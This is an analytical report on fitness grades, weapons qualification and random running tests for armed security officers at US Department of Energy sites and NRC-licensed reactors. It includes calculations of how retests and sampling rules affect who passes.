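The mix of grades varied far more than the sites' missions alone would explain. Pantex had 285 SPO-Is, the grade for fixed posts, while Los Alamos and the Idaho National Laboratory had none. Those laboratories also had fixed posts, but their union agreements did not yet include the grade, so some SPO-IIs staffed them. Three of the six sites still used an older definition of SPO-II that let some officers qualify on the easier of DOE's two combat standards. An SPO-II at one site could therefore have met a lower fitness standard than an SPO-II at another,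 which is a serious flaw because commanders are supposed to be able to judge from the grades what their officers can do.

The differences also made it hard for sites to help each other. Guards used three models of handgun and four types of grenade launcher, and had trained differently. If the guards at one site went on strike, officers from another could not easily replace them.

GAO also found that DOE let officers who could no longer meet the standard for their grade "fall back" to a less demanding position, but only if one was open. The six sites had only 110 unarmed positions, less than 5 percent of the total, and a contractor official and a union representative said that some had been cut for budget reasons. Moving down could also lower an officer's pay. At Savannah River, the top rate was $25.92 an hour for an SPO-III and $18.81 for an unarmed officer, a drop of 27 percent. At Pantex,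 the same move meant a 10 percent drop.

According to *Senate Hearing 111-893*, DOE was cutting retirees' health benefits and closing traditional pensions to new employees just as older guards faced higher standards that they would find progressively harder to meet. The grading of posts was an issue in the dispute behind the 2007 strike at Pantex. The plant had initially classed every position as requiring the tougher combat standard, which could have disqualified many of its guards. The agreement that followed let some of them qualify on the easier standard.

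DOE's federal transport agents, by contrast, had to meet the tougher standard throughout their careers but could retire at 50 after 20 years' service. A union coalition wanted the government to take over the site forces, partly to obtain similar terms. DOE rejected the idea in January 2009 because it expected high costs and little or no gain in security. GAO considered neither arrangement clearly better. It also noted that a federal takeover might hurt the older guards it was supposed to help, because they would have to compete for their jobs and would probably receive no pension credit for past service.

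A study group of DOE officials and union representatives looked for improvements within the contractor system and made 29 recommendations in June 2009. It wanted sites to rely as much as possible on posts with the less demanding combat standard, treat unarmed work as a normal part of a guard's career, and protect the pay of officers who had to move down. The group thought 14 of the recommendations were achievable mostly within existing budgets. GAO recommended that DOE carry out these 14 unless it had compelling reasons not to, and research the rest.

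The National Nuclear Security Administration, replying for DOE, generally agreed but complained that GAO had given it too little credit. GAO added some details of DOE's work and kept its judgement that progress was limited. DOE had immediately approved only one proposal, to turn the study group into a standing committee. Just over a month after the review, DOE's security chief, Podonsky (2010), accepted in testimony (*Statement of Glenn S. Podonsky*) that guards had reasonable concerns about reaching retirement but said that DOE had to balance them against its need for capable forces. The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan Report to Congress* (2011) noted that the study group had not specifically connected its recommendations with a lower risk of strikes.

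The fixed-post standard followed in 2013 and met part of the group's request. An officer who can no longer run half a mile in the required time can now remain armed if the site has a suitable post and the officer meets its other requirements. This is better than a choice between an unarmed job and no job, but it also means that a site may have armed officers who have not recently been tested on moving any distance at speed.

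### When a fixed-post officer has to move

If attackers broke through a fence well away from the gate in the earlier example, the commander could order the gate officer to block a road 300 metres away. Part 1046 permits this because its grades do not bind a commander at the scene of a "national security emergency". Part 1046 does not define that phrase, but an armed attack on weapons material would surely qualify.

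An officer trained for a fixed post is only partly prepared for mobile response. The fixed-post grade covers shooting from cover, restraining suspects and making decisions under stress, which are also useful on the road. But the officer may be slow to arrive and out of breath, and may never have practised moving with a team or working from an armoured vehicle. The risk is greatest with an officer who moved to the gate because of declining fitness, and lower with a recent recruit, who would have passed the site's toughest physical test.

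Part 1046 is right to allow the order anyway. A commander short of people should not have to leave an armed officer at a quiet gate because of a missed running time. But a site might start to rely on the exception, keeping cheaper or older officers at fixed posts while expecting them to reinforce everyone else. The word "planned" in the fixed-post rule should prevent this. If the protective strategy gives the gate officer a second position to reach, the post needs someone from a mobile grade. The same should apply if the written plan omits the move but commanders regularly make it during exercises, because the move is then planned in practice.

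DOE allows extra fitness tests only where they measure an essential function at that site, a point it emphasised in 2013 after comments on the draft rule. To add a running test for gate officers, a site would have to make running to another position part of their job, and the post would then hardly count as fixed. Training is less restricted, so a site can walk its fixed-post officers through the likely routes and include an unexpected move in an occasional exercise without making anyone's job depend on the result. It can also make sure that commanders know each officer's grade, so that they send the gate officer only when nobody better prepared is free.

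## Weapons qualification and what a passing score shows

DOE excuses fixed-post officers from the running tests but not the shooting tests. An SPO whose duties require a rifle must qualify with it, whether the officer guards a gate or serves on a special response team. Reactor officers must also qualify with every weapon their plant assigns them. Under both systems, a passing score counts as evidence that an officer is fit to carry a gun on duty, so it matters what the tests measure and how easily a poor shooter can pass them.

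### Qualification, proficiency, marksmanship and fighting

Weapons qualification is a timed shooting test on an approved course. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a DOE officer must load, operate and fire the weapon accurately and safely, clear it afterwards, and reach a minimum score. A proficiency demonstration is also timed and requires the same handling, including accurate fire, but the examiner does not have to score the targets and can pass or fail the officer on criteria set in advance.

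Marksmanship, the ability to put a bullet where the shooter intends, is narrower than either. An accurate shooter can still fail a qualification by fumbling a reload or running out of time.

An ordinary qualification course tests little of what an officer has to do during an attack. The officer has to notice the attackers, tell them apart from colleagues, decide whether to fire, use cover and keep in radio contact, while somebody may be shooting back. On the course, the officer knows roughly when the shooting will start and where the targets will be, and the targets can't shoot back.

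A passing score shows that an officer handled one weapon safely and hit the target often enough on one occasion, under known conditions. This is useful because someone who cannot shoot adequately on a calm range is unlikely to do so in an attack, and safe handling protects colleagues on every shift. But the test is better at ruling out people who should not be armed than at identifying those who would fight well.

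### The two sets of tests

The table compares the rules for power reactors with those for DOE sites.

| | Power reactors (NRC) | DOE sites |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | Daylight, night and tactical | DOE-approved courses in daylight and reduced light |
| Pass marks | 70% for handgun and shotgun, 80% for rifle, 80% for the tactical course | Set by each approved course; Part 1046 gives no figures |
| Usual interval | One year | Six months |
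| Attempts | No limit in Section VI | Two, then remedial training and two more |
| After failure | No armed duty until the officer qualifies | Suspension after two failures; loss of SPO status after two more |
| Recurring failure | No specific rule in Section VI | Removal after needing remedial training in three consecutive periods |
| Weapons tied to a post | Qualification | Proficiency demonstration |

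A percentage score on the NRC's weapons qualification means little unless the reader knows which course the officers shot. Section VI lets a licensee use any law enforcement course or a nationally recognised equivalent, so two plants could both report an average of 85 percent after shooting at different distances and with different time limits.

The NRC's 2009 training guide gives the example of a handgun course in which the officer fires 60 rounds at a B-27, a standard silhouette target, for a maximum of 300 points, or five per round. A pass is 210 points. One officer could reach 210 by placing 42 rounds in the highest-scoring zone and missing the target completely with the other 18. Another could get the same score by hitting the target with all 60 rounds but placing many of them off centre. In a real attack, the first officer's misses could endanger colleagues. A limit on complete misses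 would distinguish between the two officers, but Section VI does not set one.

The guide lets plants with short ranges use smaller targets to stand in for distant ones. A half-size target simulates twice the distance. It reproduces what the officer sees through the sights, but not the effect of wind or bullet drop over the longer distance. Officers should qualify with the rifle's main sighting system and train with any others the protective strategy calls for. A new brand or model of main sight may require a separate qualification unless the plant documents that the new sight is similar enough to the old one.

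Tinted eyewear is acceptable for night training, but the guide advises against dark glasses or welder's goggles when an officer shoots the night qualification course. The course should reasonably approximate how dark the site would be if its lights failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the guide in 2021 and published a draft of a further revision in June 2026, so a plant may now be working from different examples.

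DOE leaves less to the site than the NRC does. The Code of Federal Regulations requires standard courses with a time limit, a maximum amount of ammunition and a minimum percentage score. Where no standard course exists for a weapon, the site must write day and reduced-light courses and get approval from the local federal security official, then from the responsible DOE programme office. An outsider cannot compare DOE's pass marks with the NRC's from the regulations alone, because DOE's are set in the individual courses.

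### Failing at a DOE site

A DOE officer gets two attempts to qualify with each weapon. The person in charge of the range must make sure the officer understands that an attempt is for qualification, and from then on it counts. This rule prevents an instructor from calling a bad round practice and a good one the test. Auditors can also ask an officer to shoot during a visit, and a failure then counts as the first failed attempt.

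An officer who fails both attempts with a primary weapon loses the authority to carry firearms and make arrests. To regain it, the officer must complete remedial training that covers basic handling and safety as well as the officer's particular faults. The officer then gets two more attempts and loses SPO status after failing both.

Part 1046 also limits how often an officer can rely on remedial training to qualify, but its wording is inconsistent. One sentence requires a site to remove an officer who needs remedial training with the same type of weapon in three consecutive periods, which for a primary weapon means losing SPO status altogether. Another sentence bans a fourth round of remedial training, but that ban would be unnecessary if the site had already removed every such officer after the third. A contractor could read the paragraph as allowing an officer who passes after the third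 round to stay until the next failure. The first sentence is clearer and safer, and DOE should revise the second to match it.

The employer may reinstate a removed officer who can pass the current course. The officer must first find a certified firearms instructor to confirm in writing that the officer can meet the standard, and must pay for the training and the confirmation.

Section VI has no such sequence for reactors. The 2009 guide describes typical remedial training as one-to-one coaching that starts without ammunition, moves to live fire and ends with another attempt to qualify. The NRC wants instructors to review the results with the shooter to find the fault. This is sound teaching, but it sets no limit on how many times a plant may repeat the cycle.

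### Instructors, simulators and crew-served weapons

A shooting score depends partly on the person running the range, who enforces the time limits, counts the hits and decides whether a shooter whose gun jams may try again. Section VI requires reactor instructors' certificates to name the types of weapon they may teach, so a handgun certificate does not qualify someone to teach rifle. The NRC suggests law enforcement instructor courses run by the National Rifle Association or by federal, state or state-certified local agencies. DOE requires each site to designate in writing a supervisor or training officer to certify that scores are valid. Neither safeguard brings in an outsider, and the people who certify the scores usually work for the organisation that needs the officers to pass.

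Simulators let officers practise shots that would be unsafe on a range, such as firing at moving vehicles or aircraft. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a DOE simulator should allow every handling action the real weapon requires. It must register hits and misses about as accurately as the real weapon at the same distances. Its weight, balance and sights should closely match those of the real weapon, and it should imitate noise and recoil as far as technology allows.

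An SPO must complete at least one of the two qualifications each year with the real type of firearm and ammunition that flies and recoils like the duty load. The rule appears to allow a simulator for the other. This compromise is reasonable because a simulator can test whether an officer picks the right target and aims well, but only live fire can fully test control of the weapon.

A crew-served weapon needs more than one person to operate it. DOE requires the whole crew to demonstrate proficiency together in a tactical setting, using skills drawn from the site's security plan. The first demonstration must use ammunition equivalent to the duty load, but later ones may use a simulator or alternatives such as dye-marking rounds. An officer who cannot demonstrate proficiency is barred from posts with that weapon but can remain an armed SPO elsewhere.

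Testing the crew as a unit makes sense because a competent gunner cannot make up for a colleague who loads badly. However, the examiner does not have to score the targets, so a pass is weaker evidence of accuracy than a pass in an ordinary rifle qualification. This may be unavoidable because few ranges can accommodate crew-served weapons, but a site's defence often relies on them most.

### A shotgun course in the public rules

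Most courses of fire are in plans or manuals that the public cannot easily read. An exception is the old shotgun test in Section IV of Appendix B, which FindLaw prints in full. Category I guards now shoot newer courses, but the old test shows how much information a passing score can leave out.

The officer fires eight shells, four from the hip at 15 yards and four from the shoulder at 25 yards. At each distance, the officer has ten seconds to fire one shell at each of four B-27 targets. Each shell contains nine pellets, for a total of 72, and the officer passes if at least 36 land inside the black silhouettes.

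Four shells contain exactly 36 pellets, so an officer could miss every target from the hip and still pass by landing every pellet from the shoulder. The total score would not show that the officer had failed completely at one of the two distances. This example is extreme, because buckshot spreads and few people would land every pellet at 25 yards, but any course that adds stage scores together without a minimum for each stage has the same weakness.

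The reactor guide's example also uses eight buckshot shells and a maximum score of 72 points. With a 70 percent pass mark, an officer needs 51 pellets on target, which requires hits from at least six shells. Raising the mark therefore helps, although a minimum score for each distance would address the problem more directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposal would delete the old course and require a recognised one with a 70 percent pass mark.

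### The tactical course

The tactical course is the one reactor qualification that comes closer to a real fight. It should reproduce aspects of the plant's own protective strategy, and the NRC's 2009 guide lists ten elements for it. The officer fires from copies of the plant's defensive positions, carries the normal duty ammunition, distinguishes threats from bystanders, moves between cover and shoots at several targets while wearing a gas mask. Instructors hide dummy rounds in the magazines so that the gun stops unexpectedly, because shouting "malfunction" would not feel like a real stoppage.

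In the guide's scoring example, 25 targets are worth four points each, so an officer must deal with 20 of them to score 80 percent. The officer must also finish within a time limit based on the protective strategy. Seriously unsafe weapon handling stops the run, and the officer must retrain and repeat the whole course.

This is a much better test than shooting at a stationary silhouette, but the guide has some gaps. It accepts a combined score across all weapons. If a plant's course had five handgun targets and 20 rifle targets, an officer could miss every handgun target and still score 80 percent. The separate day and night handgun tests reduce this problem. The guide also acknowledges that judging the use of cover is subjective, and asks licensees only to consider penalising mistakes in some way. A plant could in principle give full marks to an officer who hit every target while standing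 in the open.

Safety also limits how the course is run. The guide calls for at least one instructor per shooter, and the instructor may have to control parts of the run. Officers must also follow a script. In the stage that tests switching from one gun to another, an officer who quickly clears a stoppage and keeps firing instead of switching fails the stage, although that might be a good response in a real attack.

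### How retests change a standard

A pass mark separates good shots from poor ones imperfectly, because scores vary between attempts. Suppose a course has 50 rounds and a pass mark of 80 percent, or 40 hits. An officer whose long-run hit rate is 75 percent is below the standard and would average 37.5 hits, but will sometimes score 40 or more and pass.

If each shot has a 75 percent chance of hitting, and no shot affects another, the number of hits follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly k hits in 50 shots is C(50, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(50−k), where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k shots hit. Passing requires at least 40 hits, and adding the chances for every k from 40 to 50 gives the officer about a 26.2 percent chance of passing a single attempt.

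With two attempts, the officer fails only by failing both, so the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − 0.262)², or about 46 percent. With four attempts, as at a DOE site after remedial training, it is about 70 percent, even if the training does not improve the officer's shooting.

| Long-run hit rate | Passes one attempt | Passes at least one of two | Passes at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
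| 75% | 26% | 46% | 70% |
| 80% | 58% | 83% | 97% |
| 85% | 88% | 99% | Over 99% |

Retests lower the standard in practice, although the required score stays the same. An officer with one attempt needs a hit rate of about 79 percent for an even chance of passing. That falls to about 76 percent with two attempts and about 73 percent with four.

Retests are worth keeping because they protect competent officers from failing by chance. An officer with an 85 percent hit rate is comfortably above the standard but would fail a single attempt 12 percent of the time, so a site that dismissed everyone who failed once would lose many competent people. A second attempt cuts that officer's chance of failing to about 1 percent. However, each extra attempt also makes a weak officer more likely to pass.

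Requiring several passes has the opposite effect. If the 75 percent officer had to pass a day course and a night course, and shot equally well on both, the chance of passing both at the first attempt would be only about 7 percent. The officer would have the same chance of passing twice in a row, as the Category I rule requires after two consecutive failures. A regulator can allow for bad luck without letting weak shooters through by offering a second attempt and requiring two passes after a failure.

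The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that shots and attempts are independent. A poor grip or a badly adjusted sight can spoil a whole series of shots, which makes scores vary more than the formula predicts. Two attempts on the same morning share the same weather, fatigue and nerves, so the second may help less than the table indicates. But a little coaching between attempts may raise the officer's hit rate. Real courses also mix easy and difficult shots and often award points by zone. Accounting for these factors would change the exact percentages, but extra attempts would still make it easier for a weak shooter to pass.

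### Range scores and real shootings

Even a perfectly reliable score would measure only how well an officer shoots on a range. The obvious way to check whether scores predict performance in real shootings is to compare the two. Armed attacks on US nuclear sites are too rare for that, so the data would have to come mainly from police shootings.

Range scores could still be useful even if police officers hit much less often on the street than on the range. A street shooting may involve a moving person, poor light and no time to aim, which make it harder to hit the target even for an officer who stays calm. Average hit rates also would not show whether officers with high range scores did better in shootings than their colleagues. To find that out, researchers would need to match each officer's earlier scores with their results in later shootings, which is difficult because few officers are ever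 in a shooting.

Plant operators could partly check what these scores show without waiting for a shooting. Armed officers at reactors take both the ordinary courses and the tactical course every year, so operators could see whether those who score well on the ordinary courses also do well on the tactical one. If they do not, the ordinary score is little evidence of how well an officer shoots while moving, changing weapons and deciding which targets are threats. A close match would be more encouraging, although officers are not under fire on either kind of course.

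The tactical course adds some pressure. The NRC's guide suggests having officers run the distance in the plant's most demanding response timeline before they shoot, and having them simulate messages to the central alarm station. Heavy breathing and divided attention make shooting harder, but they don't reproduce the fear of being shot. An officer who copes well with the exertion could still cope badly with that fear, and the scores would not show it.

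### From police handguns to rifles behind cover

Police hit rates in sudden street encounters would be a poor guide to how often a nuclear security officer would hit from a prepared position. The nuclear officer's rifle is easier to hold steady than a handgun, and the officer can often rest it on something solid. The position may have bullet-resistant walls and a known field of fire, and fences and alarms may give some warning and slow the attackers.

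Other differences favour the attackers. The government expects nuclear guards to face a planned assault, possibly by several people with powerful weapons, whereas many police shootings involve a single suspect. The officer may be wearing a gas mask, shooting in the dark at a much greater distance, or waiting a long time between bursts of fire. An officer forced out of the position loses most of its benefits and may have to use a handgun at close range. Police experience is then more relevant, especially for mobile responders.

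Fear is a problem in both settings. There is no obvious reason a rifle would make an officer immune to anxiety, although a stable position and a good sight may leave more room for error. How much accuracy an officer would lose is uncertain, but researchers could measure it by having nuclear officers perform the same shooting task from a copy of their own position, with and without an opponent who can hit them. Sites already have much of what they would need, including the simulated weapons they use in force-on-force exercises.

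Section VI requires reactor training plans to include firing under stress. The 2009 guide's examples of stress are mostly physical or technical, such as running, noise, time limits, darkness and jammed guns. These are useful, but none requires an opponent who can hit the officer. The guide allows simulated weapons for combat training, so a plant could add such an opponent without a rule change.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal would keep the reactor pass marks at 70 and 80 percent but delete the list of required firearms subjects, including firing under stress and combat firing by day and night. A plan would only have to describe training in how to handle the weapon and how it works. The tactical course would remain, and the NRC says it would generally keep the deleted training methods in its guidance as one acceptable approach. But practice that comes closer to the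 conditions of an attack would become optional. If the NRC wants to give plants more freedom, it would do better to relax the choice of course and keep stress training in the rule.

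## Physical fitness standards and how they are tested

Armed officers may have to run, climb stairs or drag a colleague to safety during an attack, so both US regulators require them to be fit, though by different standards. At reactors, each licensee designs a test based on the work at its own site. DOE sets national running times for officers in mobile roles, but it accepts a physician's prediction that an officer would meet them, so most officers do not take the running test in a given year.

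### A site's own test or a national time

Under Section VI of Appendix B, which FindLaw reproduces, the fitness test for armed officers at a reactor must demonstrate strength, endurance and agility that match their duties in normal and emergency conditions. It must account for exertion, stress and exposure to the weather, and simulate conditions at the site. Officers repeat the test every year. Section VI sets no distance, weight or time, so the licensee chooses them and describes the test in its training and qualification plan.

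Suppose a plant's protective strategy requires responders to leave a ready room, climb three flights of stairs and be in place to defend a raised position within two minutes. The plant could test them on the same task, in armour and carrying a rifle, and two minutes would be the obvious time limit. An officer who passed would have done something close to the real job. But Section VI does not require the licensee to base the time limit on its protective strategy, and a generous limit would let almost anyone pass.

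DOE's standards are easier to compare. The Code of Federal Regulations sets three of them for security police officers (SPOs).

| Standard | Who must meet it | Run | 40-yard dash from prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed post | All SPOs | None | None |
| Basic | SPOs with mobile defensive duties | Half a mile in 4:40 | 8.5 seconds |
| Advanced | SPOs who move extensively on foot, and special response teams | One mile in 8:30 | 8.0 seconds |

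The fixed-post standard requires officers to get into and out of firing positions, use self-defence techniques and restrain a suspect. It does not include a run. It is the only standard that every SPO must physically demonstrate every year, because no physician can excuse them from it.

Officers who take the running tests must complete the run and the dash on the same day, which the Department of Energy regards as a sign of overall conditioning. In 2013, however, it explained that an officer who passes the mile but fails the dash does not have to repeat the mile at the next attempt. An officer can therefore qualify without passing both on the same day.

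The National Nuclear Security Administration may set tougher times than the national ones at weapons sites. It added this power to the 2013 rule during DOE's final internal review, after the public had commented.

Category I fuel factories combine the two approaches. Appendix B requires a timed programme of practical exercises with objectives the licensee sets, and a separate section of Part 73 adds running tests. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed letting these licensees set their own criteria for the test in that section too. Guards would take that test every six months, except those who staff alarm stations or control access at entrances and never fill in as responders.

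The Commission describes this change as following the reactor approach, although reactor officers take their test only once a year. It also proposes to drop the requirement that fitness tests at reactors simulate site conditions, such as stairs, while adding the same requirement to the Category I rule, which covers fuel factories. There is no obvious reason to treat guards at the two kinds of site differently.

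### A physician's forecast in place of the run

The Department of Energy's (DOE's) running times are older than its current rule. *Protective Force Personnel Medical, Physical Readiness, Training, and Access Authorization Standards* (2012), the proposal that led to the rule, kept the times even though DOE had come to rely less on officers' ability to run since 1993. But it proposed that only a sample of mobile officers take the running test each year.

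Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a physician now decides each year whether each mobile officer is healthy enough to do the job and attempt the run, and whether the officer has a "reasonable expectation" of passing. To make the second decision, the physician considers past qualifying times, pulse recovery after exertion, strength, freedom of movement and the results of the officer's twice-yearly fitness assessments. An officer whom the physician expects to pass has met the standard for the year, unless the employer has drawn that officer's name for a random test.

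A forecast that an officer will fail the run goes to the physician in charge of the site's medical programme. If that physician agrees, the officer may ask to run anyway and must then pass within 30 days of the medical certification. An officer who declines to run loses the mobile duties immediately. New SPOs, officers moving to a tougher standard, and those returning from an absence that included their qualification date must run regardless of a physician's forecast.

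Some commenters objected that predicting running times was not a physician's job and would expose physicians to malpractice claims. The Department of Energy replied that judging whether people can do their work is a normal part of occupational medicine, and in the final rule it separated this prediction more clearly from the decision about health. The reply is reasonable because the health decision is the one that protects the officer, and physicians already made it under the old rule. A mistaken prediction puts a slow officer in a mobile post, which is mainly a security problem.

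Other commenters feared that officers would neglect their fitness if few of them had to run. DOE replied that officers must be able to meet the standard all year. The twice-yearly assessments help, but they need not include running, and officers cannot fail them.

The fear seems justified. If each officer has a one in ten chance of selection every year, the chance of never being selected is about 59 percent over five years (0.9⁵) and about 35 percent over ten. An officer could easily go that long without a timed run, and the past times a physician consults would become less useful every year. DOE's auditors can ask any officer to run during a visit, which makes it riskier to neglect fitness completely, but the rule does not set how often they must ask.

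DOE expected the change to reduce exposure to injury from the running tests by 90 percent. That figure measures the drop in the number of test runs. Injuries could fall by less, because officers who rarely run hard may be more likely to get hurt when they are selected for a test.

### When a sample becomes a test for everyone

The random runs are meant to show whether physicians' forecasts are accurate. At the start of the testing year, employers draw 10 percent of the officers in each running category, plus alternates. They must keep the names from the officers and the physicians until the forecasts are complete. This is a good rule because a physician who knew which officers would run might judge them more strictly than the rest.

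If fewer than 90 percent of the tested officers in a category pass on the first attempt, everyone in that category at the site must run. In a category of 200 officers, for example, the site tests 20, and at least 18 must pass to avoid full testing.

The binomial formula used earlier for shooting scores also gives the chance of three or more failures among 20 officers, which is 1 minus the combined chance of zero, one or two. This is about 32 percent if a tenth of the force would fail and about 79 percent if a fifth would. These figures are for independent draws. A site cannot draw the same officer twice, but correcting for that changes the figures by less than two percentage points.

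| Officers in category | Officers tested | Failures that trigger full testing | Chance if 5% would fail | Chance if 10% would fail | Chance if 20% would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 9% | 26% | 62% |
| 200 | 20 | 3 | 8% | 32% | 79% |
| 500 | 50 | 6 | 4% | 38% | 95% |

The sample works well in a large category but poorly in a small one. With 50 officers, one failed run means everyone must run, which will happen in almost a quarter of years even if only one officer in 20 is too slow. With 200 officers, if a fifth would fail, the force still has about a 21 percent chance of avoiding full testing in any one year. But its chance of avoiding it two years in a row is only about 4 percent, so a serious decline in fitness should not go unnoticed for long.

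Returning to sampling is harder than staying in it. Full testing lasts at least a year, and 95 percent of the category must pass before it can end. If 7 percent of a category of 200 would fail, the site would trigger full testing in only about 16 percent of years. Once in full testing, though, it could expect 14 failures, four more than the 95 percent requirement allows. The best argument for that requirement may be that officers would probably train harder if they all knew they had to run.

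Individual officers get more leeway than the site. The Code of Federal Regulations allows an officer up to five attempts in 30 days, followed if necessary by up to 30 days of remedial training and one more attempt. An officer who fails at first but passes a later attempt keeps the post but still counts as a failure in the site's percentage, which is sensible because officers would not get a second attempt in a real attack.

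### What the percentages refer to

These calculations assume that a site tests exactly 10 percent of the category, but the wording is less clear. One sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the site to test 10 percent, while a later one excuses the remaining alternates only once 10 percent have *passed*. Under that reading, a site with 200 officers in the category would keep testing until 20 had passed, with an alternate replacing each one who failed.

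A third failure would still trigger full testing, because with 20 passes it would lower the pass rate from 91 to 87 percent. But the site might have to test as many as 22 officers, giving a third failure more chances to occur. The chance of full testing rises from 32 to 38 percent if a tenth of the force would fail, and from 79 to 85 percent if a fifth would.

Another provision bases the "percentage thresholds" on the total number of officers in the category at the start of the year. Read literally, this could mean that 180 of the 200 officers must pass, so full testing would begin only after the 21st failure. DOE almost certainly did not intend this, because a sample of about 20 officers would almost never produce 21 failures and the safeguard would be useless.

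The total is better read as fixing the sample size and therefore the number of failures allowed. Under this reading, a site cannot shrink the sample when officers leave during the year. It also cannot make up for failures by testing more alternates, even though 27 passes would bring a site with three failures back to exactly 90 percent. The rule also forbids a second draw, so a site should draw plenty of alternates the first time. If it runs out of names before testing enough officers, it misses the 90 percent threshold.

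The Department of Energy revised this passage in 2013 because commenters found the random testing confusing. A short table showing how many officers to test and how many failures are allowed for each category size would have been clearer.

### How fit the runs require an officer to be

Physicians may use the metabolic equivalent, or MET, to help predict whether an officer can finish a run in time. One MET is roughly the energy a person uses at rest, equivalent to 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. A person with an aerobic capacity of ten METs can take in oxygen at ten times that rate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a capacity of 12 METs or more is a good sign that an officer can run the mile in time, and seven or more is a good sign for the half mile.

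The standard equation for running on level ground provides a check on these figures. It estimates oxygen use, in millilitres per kilogram per minute, as 0.2 times the speed in metres per minute, plus 3.5 for the body's resting needs.

Running a mile (1,609 metres) in 8.5 minutes requires an average speed of 189.3 metres per minute. Oxygen use is then 0.2 × 189.3 + 3.5, or about 41.4 millilitres, and dividing by 3.5 gives 11.8 METs. Running half a mile in 4:40 requires an average speed of 172 metres per minute and about 38 millilitres of oxygen, or 10.9 METs.

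The indicator for the mile therefore matches the run almost exactly, but the one for the half mile is nearly four METs too low. By the same equation, an officer working at seven METs would need about seven minutes and 40 seconds to cover half a mile, three minutes over the limit. This figure is rough because most people would be walking at that speed, but the gap is too large to be a rounding error.

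Anaerobic energy, which muscles can release briefly without oxygen, may be part of the explanation. It lets people run faster for a few minutes than their aerobic capacity alone would allow. It matters more in a half-mile run than in a mile, so a lower indicator makes some sense.

An officer with a capacity of 7 METs could meet only about 64 percent of the 10.9-MET demand aerobically, so anaerobic sources would have to supply at least 36 percent of the energy for an effort lasting almost five minutes. The share would be higher still because oxygen uptake takes time to rise after the start. If anaerobic sources supplied 20 percent of the energy, the officer would need a capacity of about 8.7 METs. Even at 30 percent, the officer would need 7.6 METs.

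Anaerobic effort also helps in the mile, so some officers with a capacity below 11.8 METs could run it within the time limit. The 12-MET indicator is therefore slightly cautious and the seven-MET one is lax, which suggests that DOE did not derive them in the same way. Seven METs might refer to a treadmill workload that an officer completes comfortably rather than to a maximum, but the rule describes it as a sign of sufficient aerobic capacity. Neither indicator is much use for predicting performance in the dash, which lasts seconds and depends on strength, agility and anaerobic power.

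The Department of Energy (DOE) added both figures to the final rule because commenters asked for them. They are optional, and DOE did not want physicians to use them as the only test. A careful physician would also look at an officer's weight, recovery and recent times. A physician who relied heavily on the lower figure would clear officers who cannot run the half mile fast enough, and the mistake would show up only in the random sample. DOE should raise the lower figure to about nine METs or explain what it measures.

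### Whether a timed run predicts performance in armour

DOE presents the random runs as a way to validate its evaluation programme. The runs can test how well physicians predict run times, but not whether those times indicate how well officers would defend a site.

Several commenters asked the Department of Energy (DOE) to change the running requirements. DOE replied in 2013 that it still needed officers to show they could get up from the ground and run the distance in time. It invited information about other agencies' standards but cited no study comparing run times with performance on duty. The case for these distances and times therefore rests on DOE's judgement, which is hard to reconcile with its argument that sites now rely less on running.

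The runs test abilities relevant to the job. An officer under fire might well have to get up from a prone position and sprint 40 yards, and good aerobic fitness helps anyone recover between bursts of effort. But the rule does not require officers to run in armour or carry a weapon, and the weight of that equipment changes who does well.

Two officers who run a mile in the same time without equipment can finish at different times when they carry it. For example, one officer might weigh 60 kilograms and the other 95, and both might run the mile in 8:30 without equipment. Carrying 15 kilograms of armour, ammunition and weapons adds 25 percent to the lighter officer's total weight and about 16 percent to the heavier officer's. If the energy needed to run rises in proportion to total weight, and each officer works as hard as before, the lighter one would take about 10:38 and the heavier one about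 9:51, a difference of 47 seconds.

Real equipment also restricts breathing and movement, and stairs or a casualty would add demands that a flat run leaves out. A reactor's site-specific test seems better in this respect because it can include all of them, but the licensee could still set the wrong pass mark.

DOE could settle much of this at little cost. Sites already time a random tenth of their mobile officers each year, and they could ask the same officers to cover a real response route in full equipment, then compare the results. If the fast runners also reached their positions first, the mile run would be a cheap and useful substitute for a more elaborate test. If they did not, DOE would have good reason to replace it. Physicians have already screened out the least fit officers, which would probably make the link look weaker than it is, so sites should include officers who received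 unfavourable forecasts and chose to run.

### Age, sex and disability

DOE applies the same times to men and women of every age. Aerobic capacity tends to decline with age and is lower on average among women, so any fixed time will exclude more older officers and more women. That is acceptable if the job requires the speed. The speed needed to respond to an attack does not depend on the officer's age, and an age-adjusted time would measure how an officer compares with others of the same age rather than whether the officer can reach a position soon enough.

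The argument only works if the time limit reflects what the job requires, so the missing evidence matters for fairness as well as security. If officers who take five minutes to run half a mile could do the job just as well, the current limit excludes people without reason. DOE's 2013 discussion of the fitness rule covered disability and keeping mature officers, but it did not address sex. A site-specific test would not necessarily be fairer, because one that involved dragging a heavy dummy could exclude more women than a run would. It would also need to be based on what officers have to do.

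DOE helped older officers by testing them less often and creating the fixed-post standard, but it did not change the required run times. This keeps a single definition of a mobile officer. It also means that someone can hold a mobile post for years based on forecasts that they would pass the run, then lose it if they are selected to run and fail.

The rule is inconsistent about what happens to an officer who fails to requalify. One paragraph of the Code of Federal Regulations removes the officer from armed status altogether, while others remove the officer only from duties that require the failed standard. The Department of Energy supported the milder version in its 2013 explanation. That version also makes more sense, because running a mile too slowly does not make an officer who meets the fixed-post standard unsafe with a gun.

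Disability law shaped the rule more directly. The Americans with Disabilities Act does not allow Department of Energy (DOE) contractors to reject officers just because of a diagnosis. A physician must judge whether each officer can perform the essential functions of the job, with reasonable accommodation if necessary, without posing a serious danger to themselves or others. DOE therefore dropped its old system of medical disqualifications and waivers.

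Nobody can waive the running times. An officer with a temporary illness or injury may get up to six months' extra time to meet them, and never more than a year in total, but cannot do the duties that require them in the meantime. Poor fitness does not qualify an officer for extra time.

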